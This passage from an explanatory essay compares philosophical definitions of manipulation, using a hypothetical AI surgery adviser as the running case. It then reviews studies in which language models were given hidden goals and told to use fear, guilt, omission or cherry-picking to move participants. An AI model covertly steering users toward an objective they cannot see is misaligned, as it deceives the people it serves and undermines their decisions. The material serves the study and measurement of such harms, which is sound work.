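Except in the case of the trained persuader, suppose that the adviser has beliefs and aims, as a human adviser would.

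### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions she can normally rely on and so keeps her from noticing it. The influencer must also intend it to be hidden.

They argue that people who are persuaded or coerced know why they are acting. Someone who hands over her purse at gunpoint has little choice, but she knows she is doing it because of the threat. A manipulated person does not fully understand why she acted as she did, and feels like a puppet when she finds out.

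Two examples show how this view differs from its rivals. In the first, a man loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and his friends openly put martinis in front of him until he gives in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because he can see what his friends are doing and take it into account. In the second, friends who know that he worries about his weight secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He reads them and stays sober. Susser and colleagues argue that this is manipulation even though he makes the better decision.

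Some manipulation seems to happen in the open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein demonstrated this in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). When the interviewer asked him to define manipulation, he said that he had worked on his book for 15 years, that he would be terribly sad if people disliked it, and that he had two children and two dogs. He was obviously playing on the interviewer's sympathy, and he then pointed out that he had just committed an act of manipulation.

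Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the listener cannot resist it, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can resist but gives in. This is consistent, but it puts guilt trips she could resist in the same category as honest argument, which they describe as the model of respectful influence. Most people would want a definition that separates the two.

Researchers who study AI systems often prefer this account anyway, perhaps because they can set up a hidden aim in an experiment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective the user cannot see.

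### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a manipulator as leading someone astray by adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Her strongest desire should be for what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. On this account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone further from these ideals.

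The trickery account explains why lies, temptation and sulking all count as manipulation. It also covers true statements. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money pays its administrators. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation, although he rejects it.

Noggle judges an influence by the influencer's own ideals, for two reasons. First, lying works in a similar way, since a person who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) names this family of theories after its focus on the influencer. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that an advertiser who sincerely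 believes his own absurd claims is not manipulating anyone, although he may be at fault in other ways. The same would apply to a clinic that had convinced itself that a worthless operation worked.

Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who nags for a phone tricks nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answered in 2025 that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That explanation fits some parents who give in, but others may sensibly decide that it is worth giving the teenager a phone to stop the nagging.

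*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) raises the more serious objection to Noggle's account, which concerns manipulation for someone's own good. Suppose a doctor words the risks of treatment in a way that leads a severely depressed patient to make the choice she would endorse if she were well. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, though not wrongly. On Noggle's account, however, the doctor is only offering a kind of counsel, because he is moving her toward what he considers ideal.

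### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts words or actions as manipulative when they do not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. He argues that such influence fails to respect people's autonomy and insults their dignity. It may also leave them worse off, because their choices may then serve the manipulator. Unlike Noggle's definition, this one does not depend on what the influencer wants, and it easily covers an open guilt trip.

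Sunstein's definition leaves unclear how much reflection an influence must invite to engage a person's powers of reflection "sufficiently". A nurse who tells a patient not to drive after an anaesthetic invites hardly any reflection, but nobody would call her manipulative. Susser and colleagues object that how much is enough is a question about values, and that this undermines Sunstein's own example. He allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. But if the rescuers were right to deceive the kidnapper, they presumably engaged his powers of reflection as much as they ought to have, so the definition implies that they did not manipulate him.

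Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, asks his critics to separate the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. Separating them answers the kidnapping objection only if we can measure sufficient reflection without first deciding how the rescuers ought to behave, and he has not shown how to do that. Barnhill (2016), in another commentary on his essay, discusses responses that properly involve no deliberation. Falling in love might be one. A con artist who fakes affection manipulates his victim, but not by cutting short deliberation that she ought to have gone through.

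### Reasons as tools

All these definitions suggest that a manipulator gets people to think or choose badly, but Gorin argues that someone can manipulate using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives her sensible advice and true information to earn her trust. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything she came to believe was well supported, and she had good reason to trust him. But if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her all along.

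In another example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She knows that voters oppose her plans, so she adopts whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well. Gorin allows us to assume that these policies are also right. Noggle could perhaps reply that she hides a fact the voters would consider relevant. On Gorin's account, though, she is manipulative because she cares whether her reasons work and not whether they are good, even if she gives good reasons because they often work best.

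Gorin's later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The encyclopedia's main objection is that there are many kinds of reason. If a patient has good reason to have surgery given what she believes, but poor reason given the facts, it is unclear which of these the influence has to track. The definition may also be too broad, because it could cover a barrister who argues as well as he can for whichever side hires him, and we don't usually say that he manipulates the judge.

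Klenk's definition doesn't require manipulators to intend to mislead anyone. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence while disregarding whether it reveals reasons for the other person to do as they wish. For example, a salesman might mention his grandchildren because he has noticed that customers then buy more. Even if he has no wish to mislead them, he is manipulative under this definition if he has never considered whether his grandchildren are a reason to buy what he sells.

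Klenk's account covers guilt trips and nagging, but it may also count ordinary behavior as manipulative. People dress up for a first date without considering whether their clothes reveal anything about what they are like to live with. Negligence also seems the wrong word for the worst manipulators. Iago, who destroys Othello with hints and a stolen handkerchief, carefully chooses the false reasons he supplies. Klenk could say that Iago also fails to aim at revealing reasons, but that leaves out much of what makes him a villain.

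### Four dimensions for AI systems

All these definitions were first developed to describe manipulation by people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions that a definition for machines might use and the problems with each, but does not offer a single definition.

The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person. Suppose a developer rewards the adviser whenever a patient books surgery. The path is then

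adviser's wording → patient's belief → booking → reward

so the adviser has an incentive to change her belief. If specialists instead scored each answer for accuracy before any patient saw it, the path would bypass her. It would still run through the specialists, however, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that confident language may fool people who rate answers. An incentive alone does not make a system manipulative, because it may never learn to act on it.

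Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, so intent does not require a mind. There is no agreed way to measure intent. But if intent were not required, a system that produced a manipulative sentence once, at random, during training would count as a manipulator.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, a view close to that of Susser and colleagues. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is an unreliable test of covertness, because they may be mistaken and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

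The last dimension is harm. By one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to the patient requires knowing what she would have done otherwise. She might have read a leaflet, asked a different chatbot or put off the decision for a year, and each alternative gives a different answer. Even if we knew which one to compare against, people disagree about which changes in a person are bad for her.

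### How the definitions judge the five consultations

The table applies the five philosophical definitions to the patient's consultations, as described above.

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Too little reflection | Failure to track reasons | Negligence about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening animation | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Missing outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
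| Well-meant exaggeration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closing remark | If she cannot see its purpose | If the adviser thinks her questions matter | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Trained persuader | No | No | Possibly | No | Yes |

The frightening animation is not manipulative under any of the definitions. The patient can see why the adviser is showing it to her, it concerns a real risk, and the figure of 2 in 100 lets her weigh that risk. The same animation would be manipulative if the adviser showed it to get her to choose a more profitable treatment. Gorin describes a similar case, in which politicians frighten the public before introducing a security bill that will enrich their backers.

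Under all the definitions, leaving out the outcomes is manipulative, even though every frame is accurate. Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, lists hiding crucial information as one way to manipulate, and Noggle says the same of deliberately omitting relevant facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. But the definitions agree only if the omission is deliberate. If the adviser had used the hill animation only because it was the first one in the folder, Noggle would not call this manipulation. Klenk still would, and Sunstein might too, since the patient would have just as little to reflect on.

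They also agree that the well-meant exaggeration is manipulative. The adviser wants the patient to be happy, but it gives her a number it believes is false. For Susser and colleagues, most deception is manipulation, and a good purpose makes no difference. This is probably right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A patient who recovered well could still resent the adviser for making up her mind for her.

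Noggle and Gorin no longer agree if the adviser misleads the patient without saying anything false. Suppose it tells her that 98 in 100 patients avoid nerve injury, because "2 in 100 are injured" would scare her more than it thinks reasonable. Noggle would call this counsel, since the adviser is trying to correct her fear. Gorin, judging by his example of the depressed patient, would call it manipulation.

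The definitions differ most on the closing remark. A true report of a consensus is evidence, and sometimes there is nothing left to discuss. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them pay their taxes. The statement was true, but they still call it plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. By the same reasoning, the adviser manipulates the patient if she takes the remark for ordinary information, but not if she can tell that the adviser is trying to change the subject. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the adviser itself thinks physiotherapy is worth discussing. Sunstein's definition most simply counts the remark as manipulative, because it is meant to stop her deliberating. But it would seem odd to call a tired doctor manipulative for ending a consultation with the same words after an hour of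 questions, and his definition needs the word "sufficiently" to avoid that.

Such splits lead some philosophers to doubt that manipulation has a definition. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen thinks that influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. For the closing remark, that would mean asking whether the patient still had questions that the consensus did not answer.

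### Whether an emotional appeal can be rational persuasion

Someone who distrusts all emotional appeals might argue as follows:

1. Rational persuasion works by giving people reasons that they can examine.
2. An appeal to emotion moves people without giving them a reason.
3. So an appeal to emotion is not rational persuasion.
4. Any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is manipulation.
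5. So an appeal to emotion is manipulation, unless it is coercion.

Few people dispute the opening description of rational persuasion, but the claim that emotional appeals give no reason is more doubtful. Noggle borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention, so that fear makes us notice the tornado and not the wallpaper. The patient may have read "nerve injury, 2%" without realising that it could mean a numb leg for the rest of her life. If so, the animation frightens her by making her aware of that possibility.

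Other emotional appeals give people no new information. A smoker who sees the same photograph of a diseased lung every day already knows what it shows, but it may make her give more weight to a danger she had stopped thinking about. Whether that counts as giving her a reason depends on how broadly we define "reason". Noggle, who uses the word narrowly, imagines someone describing starving children vividly so that a listener will feel as sad as the facts warrant. He considers this non-rational persuasion but not manipulation.

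The argument fails mainly because not everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several counterexamples, including graphic films about texting while driving and appeals to the Golden Rule, in which we imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what we plan to do. Parents make this appeal when they ask a child "How would you like it?", and it would be strange to call them all manipulators.

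But the encyclopedia also points out that if some emotional appeals are rational, we still need a way to tell which ones. Under Noggle's ideals, which provide a partial answer, the emotion should fit the facts and be relevant to the decision. In his example, Jill has good reason to worry about losing her job. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her fear fits the facts but is not relevant to which family they visit.

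An adviser could make a subtler version of this mistake by depicting only one of two risks. Suppose the operation injures a nerve in 2 of 100 patients, but leaving the back untreated causes similar damage in 3 of 100. If the patient sees an animation of only the surgical injury, the risk from surgery will probably seem larger to her, although it is smaller. Her fear is a fitting response to the injury and is relevant to her decision, but it pushes her toward the riskier option. The adviser would have to depict both risks, or neither, for the fear to help her choose.

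### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The argument that the trained persuader cannot manipulate anyone is shorter:

1. Manipulation requires an intention.
2. The trained persuader has no intentions.
3. So the trained persuader cannot manipulate.

Some philosophers think the first premise is too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do what he wants, together with recklessness about how he does it. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. The presents seem manipulative, although Joan does not consciously intend to cause guilt. These views weaken the requirement without removing it, since even Joan has wishes and resentments, which the trained persuader lacks.

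Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influences from natural or accidental causes do not threaten our sense of running our own lives, because we expect them. Rain, for example, might make a patient feel gloomier about surgery. But the influence of an AI adviser trained to persuade is not accidental. If the adviser tends to mention grandchildren to older patients, that is because training reinforced the wording that worked on them. The patient has much the same reason to object as if a person had chosen the words for their effect.

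Noggle requires intention for a different reason. He argues that people must be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule. A language model may not be able to tell, but its developer can find out by testing it. His argument therefore supports a rule for developers and gives little reason to excuse the system's output.

The second premise is true of the trained persuader by assumption. It may be false of real systems, at least in Carroll and colleagues' sense of planning. They describe a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, on which a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and rated the action at least as highly as any alternative. These conditions are hard to check in a language model because we can't inspect its picture of the world or its objectives.

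Another approach is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. Researchers could test an adviser on simulated patients who ignore animations and respond only to statistics. If the adviser switched to statistics, that would be some evidence of planning. If it kept producing animations, that would look more like a habit left over from training. The researchers would have to run this test without retraining the adviser, because retraining could itself cause the switch.

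Even if both premises are true, somebody may still be responsible. One option in the encyclopedia is to call the influence of such systems "manipulation-like", and another is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. The 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are close to a real example. The researchers selected open-source models' replies for predicted persuasiveness, which also made the replies less accurate. They intended the replies to persuade, but nobody chose the false claims in them.

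This dispute is therefore partly about what the word "manipulative" means. A lack of intentions in the trained persuader gives the patient little help in deciding whether to trust the advice, because the training would have selected the same words whether or not they were good reasons. Intention matters more to someone deciding whom to blame, and for the trained persuader that can only be the people who built it, sold it or chose how to reward it. Legislators have to settle the question of blame whether or not philosophers call the system manipulative.

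### Why excess persuasion is neither necessary nor sufficient

Manipulation can leave every belief exactly as strong as the evidence warrants. Suppose the adviser earns a fee if the patient has surgery, and prepares her by correctly answering four easier questions about exercise and painkillers. The formula used earlier for an adviser's record gives a 5 in 6 chance that its next answer will be right. If that is how likely she thinks it is, she has judged her evidence correctly and there is no excess persuasion. On Gorin's account, the adviser has still been manipulating her since the first answer.

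Manipulation can also change a choice without changing the relevant belief. Gorin describes a doctor who does not want to give a 90-year-old woman an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on it if he said that 90% do. Both statements give the same probability, so she could correctly tell a researcher how likely patients are to survive. A test for excess persuasion that measured only this belief would miss the manipulation.

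Conversely, people can become too confident without anyone manipulating them. Suppose the adviser shows the patient a simulation and tells her plainly that all its numbers come from the study she has already seen. She counts it as new evidence anyway, and her confidence rises from 46% to 75%. Those 29 points are excess persuasion, but the adviser hid nothing, did not try to mislead her and took care to explain what she could learn from the simulation. This would not count as manipulation under any of the five definitions.

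A change in belief is by itself weak evidence of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses such changes to test whether its interface counteracts manipulation. It follows work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives shifted users' beliefs while giving everyday advice. The researchers in those experiments knew about the hidden incentive because they had put it there, but outside a laboratory someone would have to find it.

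The direction of an adviser's errors may help distinguish manipulation from honest error. If honest errors were as likely to discourage surgery as to favour it, ten unrelated errors would all favour surgery about once in 1,000 times (1/2¹⁰). An investigator who found ten errors favouring surgery in an adviser owned by a surgical clinic would have good reason to look at how the clinic had trained it. But she would first need to check that the errors were unrelated, because an adviser that had misread one table could repeat the same honest mistake to ten patients.

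## Identifying manipulative technique in what an adviser says

An investigator often cannot see how a company trained its adviser, but she can read what the adviser tells people. Researchers who study the process of influence mark the passages that use a manipulative technique, such as exaggerating a danger. They can do this before any patient has used the adviser, and can find attempts at manipulation that would fail as well as those that would succeed.

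El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Frightening a patient with an invented danger is a process harm even if she ignores it, because it interferes with her reasoning. An outcome harm is a bad result, such as an operation she didn't need, and honest persuasion can also lead to one. In their example, someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but can't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

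### A map of persuasive mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, reviewed research in fields from psychology to robotics and held workshops with academics. They grouped the ways a language model might persuade people into six mechanisms and listed the model features that contribute to each. They also ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to cause process harm.

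| Mechanism | Some of the features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, pretending to be human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, guilt, threats, social pressure, making someone doubt her own sense of reality | Higher |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", simulating feelings, a human face | Intermediate |
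| Alteration of the choice environment | Cherry-picking, default options, framing results as gains or losses | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to someone's views, personality or mood | Lower |

They say that the ranking is inexact. They place the choice environment in the middle because every adviser has to arrange information somehow, and only some arrangements mislead. But cherry-picking can do as much damage as lying, as when the back-surgery patient heard only the ten facts in favour of her operation.

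Two years later, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used part of the map to build a test. It covers eight techniques, chosen after consulting outside experts: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, disparaging or blaming a group, making someone doubt her own perception, and making her doubt the people and institutions around her. Most of these belong to the "manipulative strategies" row. The test does not cover false expertise or cherry-picking, two of the methods that matter most in the patient's case.

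### How researchers code a transcript

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) clearly describe how they searched 50 news articles for passages likely to trigger one of nine cognitive biases, or systematic errors in judgement.

They began with a codebook that defines each technique, gives one example that counts and one that doesn't, and usually names the technique coders are most likely to confuse it with. Under the entry for authority, quoting an expert counts only if her credentials take the place of evidence. In the example that counts, "a leading nutrition expert" warns that a new formula could be devastating for children. In the example that doesn't, she reports the results of a study she led, including the number of participants and the size of the effect.

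Two coders then practised, and Fettach and De Bie dropped the biases that the coders could not reliably recognise. The coders worked separately on the real articles. They first recorded whether each technique occurred in an article, then marked the shortest passage whose removal would eliminate that technique.

The next step is to check how well the coders agree. The share of articles on which they agree is misleading for a rare technique, because two people who hardly ever mark it will agree most of the time anyway. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

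kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

One coder found appeals to popularity in 3 of the 50 articles and the other found them in 4. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90%. But coders who marked 3 and 4 articles at random would agree on about 87%, so kappa was only (0.90 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Kappa was 0.56 for appeals to authority and averaged 0.53 across all nine techniques. Fettach and De Bie call this moderate agreement, and argue that careful people can disagree in good faith about how a passage affects a reader.

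A third person, in this case Fettach, settles the disagreements. Researchers can then test a language model's labels against those of the human coders and use the model to label far more text than people could read. Finally, they compare the labels with what readers came to believe or do. Fettach and De Bie did not take this last step, so their labels show which passages seem likely to bias a reader, but not whether anyone was biased.

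### One passage of advice, coded

Suppose an AI adviser sends the back-surgery patient this message:

> (1) Dr Ward's trial found that 55 in 100 patients could walk without pain a year after surgery. (2) Leading surgeons agree that there is no point in trying physiotherapy first. (3) The operation injures a nerve in 2 of every 100 patients, which can leave a leg numb for life. (4) If you put it off, you could end up in a wheelchair.

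A coder who used the BAIT definition of authority and Akbulut and colleagues' definition of a fear appeal might label it like this:

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It names an expert, but it also gives a result that the patient can look up. |
| 2 | Authority cue | "Leading surgeons agree" takes the place of evidence, and nothing else in the message supports the claim. |
| 3 | None | It is frightening, but it describes a real risk and says how common it is. |
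| 4 | Fear appeal | Hardly anyone with her condition loses the ability to walk. |
| Missing | Omission | In the same trial, 40 in 100 patients who had physiotherapy could also walk without pain. |

The coder needs some medical knowledge to label the last sentence. The same words would be a fair warning to a patient with severe pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, because delay can then cause permanent paralysis.

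She could not tell from the message alone that its first sentence, though true, left out the comparison with physiotherapy. Only someone who had read the trial would know. Compared with physiotherapy, surgery helps about 15 more patients in every 100, which is much less impressive than 55.

### Models that react to the word "expert"

Fettach and De Bie gave six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, a short definition of each technique and up to ten coded articles as examples. With ten examples, the best model's labels for which techniques an article contained matched the human coding almost as closely as the two human coders' labels matched each other. The model scored 0.69 and the coders 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

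The models were much worse at finding the passages. The best scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the two coders. If a model's labels and the final human labels each included 100 instances of a technique, a score of 0.22 would mean that 22 matched.

Authority cues were among the techniques the models located least accurately. On average, the models reported authority cues in 30 articles, but the final human labels marked them in only 19. More than half of the passages the models marked for authority came from articles with no authority cue. Many of these passages simply contained a word such as "expert" or "study". In one article with no manipulative passages, all six models flagged a sentence that attributed a fact to a public health agency and a plain report of how many people had died.

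A model that made the same mistakes with the patient's message would flag the trial result because it names a doctor, and the warning about nerve injury because it is unpleasant. Those are the two most useful sentences in the message. An adviser trained to avoid such flags might stop telling patients about serious risks or saying where its figures came from.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because only the human coders had the full codebook. Fettach and De Bie suggest giving it to the models too, which might help them distinguish an expert who reports evidence from one who is cited in place of it.

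### What the public considers manipulative

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked the public which techniques are objectionable, whereas a codebook contains its authors' view. They compiled 42 techniques from 34 publications and grouped them into seven strategies: building rapport, negotiating, appealing to emotion, appealing to logic, appealing to authority, pointing to what other people do, and applying pressure.

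Two of the researchers looked for the seven strategies in 12 transcripts, including negotiations, requests for charity donations and a case of online grooming. Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreeing that a remark builds rapport is probably much easier than agreeing that a credential has replaced evidence.

The researchers then asked 164 people in Britain to rate 40 of the techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 meant manipulation and 7 meant coercion. Participants also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

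| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm (1 to 7) | Hidden intentions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Citing one's own credentials | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Making an emotional plea | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Referring to a superior | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Applying peer pressure | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
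| Making threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

People thought friendliness hid a speaker's intentions best, but considered it the least harmful technique. They rated guilt and peer pressure above the midpoint of the manipulation scale, even though they found the intentions behind them fairly obvious. This fits badly with the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

The scale may have shaped these answers, because it placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion. If half the participants called a technique persuasion and the other half called it coercion, it would average 4 even though no one thought it manipulative. Something like this may have happened with persistence, which averaged 4.2 but had unusually varied ratings.

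Muir and colleagues also told participants to imagine a speaker who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help with a crime. People might be more tolerant of an emotional plea from an adviser trying to protect their health. The 42 techniques that participants rated do not include omitting important facts.

### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

In an evaluation that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues compared manipulative techniques with what people went on to believe and do. Their nine studies covered finance, health and public policy and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

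Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects or less certain ones. In public policy, they considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition.

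About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In half of these conversations it was also instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other half it was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with some of their bonus, by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or ordering a trial of a supplement. At the end, they learned that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

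The researchers measured efficacy by comparing how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the AI with how often they did so after reading the cards. The figures below come from their published counts. "Changed sides" counts only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
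| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Finance was the only area where the AI had a statistically significant effect on what people did with their money. Even there, participants invested in the mix of funds they had chosen, which was not always the one the AI recommended. In public policy, the AI also made people more willing to sign a petition; 39% to 40% signed, compared with 34% of those who read the cards.

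Propensity was the share of the AI's replies that contained at least one of the eight techniques. The researchers measured it only for public policy, where they had tested the language model that did the labelling. That model labelled 30.3% of replies as containing a technique when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when the AI had only the hidden goal. Although the AI used manipulative techniques more than three times as often with the instructions, its success rate was only slightly higher (49% compared with 46%), and that difference could easily be chance.

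Participants were more likely to move toward the AI's position when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on people and institutions, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these may be due to chance. The correlations also don't show causation. The AI may have appealed to fear mainly when someone resisted, just as GPT-4 used a wider mix of tactics on consultants who kept challenging it. Appeals to fear would then correlate with failure even if they helped a little.

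The labelling model was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched people's judgements only 57% of the time on difficult passages that an earlier version had flagged. When experts reviewed a small number of these difficult passages, their labels agreed with the model's only slightly more than chance (0.15, where 0 is chance), and with laypeople's no more than chance. In simulated conversations where the AI only had to help someone decide, the labelling model flagged just 1.9% of replies, so it seems to raise few false alarms about ordinary advice. Its labels are probably more useful for comparing two versions of an adviser than for measuring exactly how often either one manipulates.

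### Why finance did not predict health

The AI beat the cards easily in finance but not in health. One of several possible reasons is that the health cards were more persuasive. Researchers had presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, and 46% of opponents changed sides after reading them. Efficacy measures the AI against the cards, so more persuasive cards make the AI look weaker.

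The AI also seems to have been worse at discussing health. When it had only the hidden goal, participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for public policy, and they found it more repetitive on that topic. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. In finance, a conversation may have helped people understand the funds better than cards could, so part of the AI's measured success there may be due to good explanation.

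Health was the only domain where the instruction to manipulate clearly made more people change sides (55% compared with 41%). Nobody coded those conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulative techniques were responsible. Participants also rated the AI as more knowledgeable and helpful when it had this instruction, so it may simply have argued better.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to act on their opinions, for example by donating, but their existing views were less likely to become stronger.

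Every adviser the participants talked to had a hidden goal, so the studies cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of talking to a well-informed AI.

### A hidden goal, with and without a list of techniques

An earlier experiment did include a neutral adviser. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each considered three imaginary situations, about either shopping or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A shopper might choose between a suitable fitness tracker, one that probably didn't exist, one over budget and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

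The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden target and earned 100 points for steering the person to it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative techniques from the psychological literature.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
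| Moved to a harmful option: shopping | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option: emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved toward the good option: shopping | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved toward the good option: emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal made a large difference, and the list of techniques added almost nothing to it. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That is true of the agent they built, but its instructions also told it to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities and to choose a strategy before each reply. It could easily have used techniques it already knew. The experiment therefore tested whether a list helps, but did not show how well an agent would do without any manipulative technique. With about 115 decisions in each group, it could also have missed a difference of ten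 percentage points.

Giving the manipulative agent a list of strategies may have made it easier to catch. In the shopping conversations, 29% of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the manipulative agent without the list and none for the neutral agent. The difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance. Most people still found both of them helpful.

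The strategy-equipped agent was mostly pleasant. When discussing shopping, it most often encouraged people to imagine how happy a product would make them (30% of replies), steered attention away from a drawback (23%) or presented a drawback as an advantage (16%). It tried to make people feel guilty in 2% of replies and hardly ever boasted of its own knowledge. A coder looking for Akbulut and colleagues' eight techniques would miss much of this, because the list doesn't include charm or changing the subject.

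Many techniques on such lists probably have small effects by themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues draw some of the evidence for their map from people's reactions to a robot's gaze or touch, and call for more research on whether flattery helps a model persuade. Vivid images and expert labels also have modest or inconsistent effects. Counting techniques is therefore a poor way to estimate excess persuasion.

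### Finding what an adviser left out

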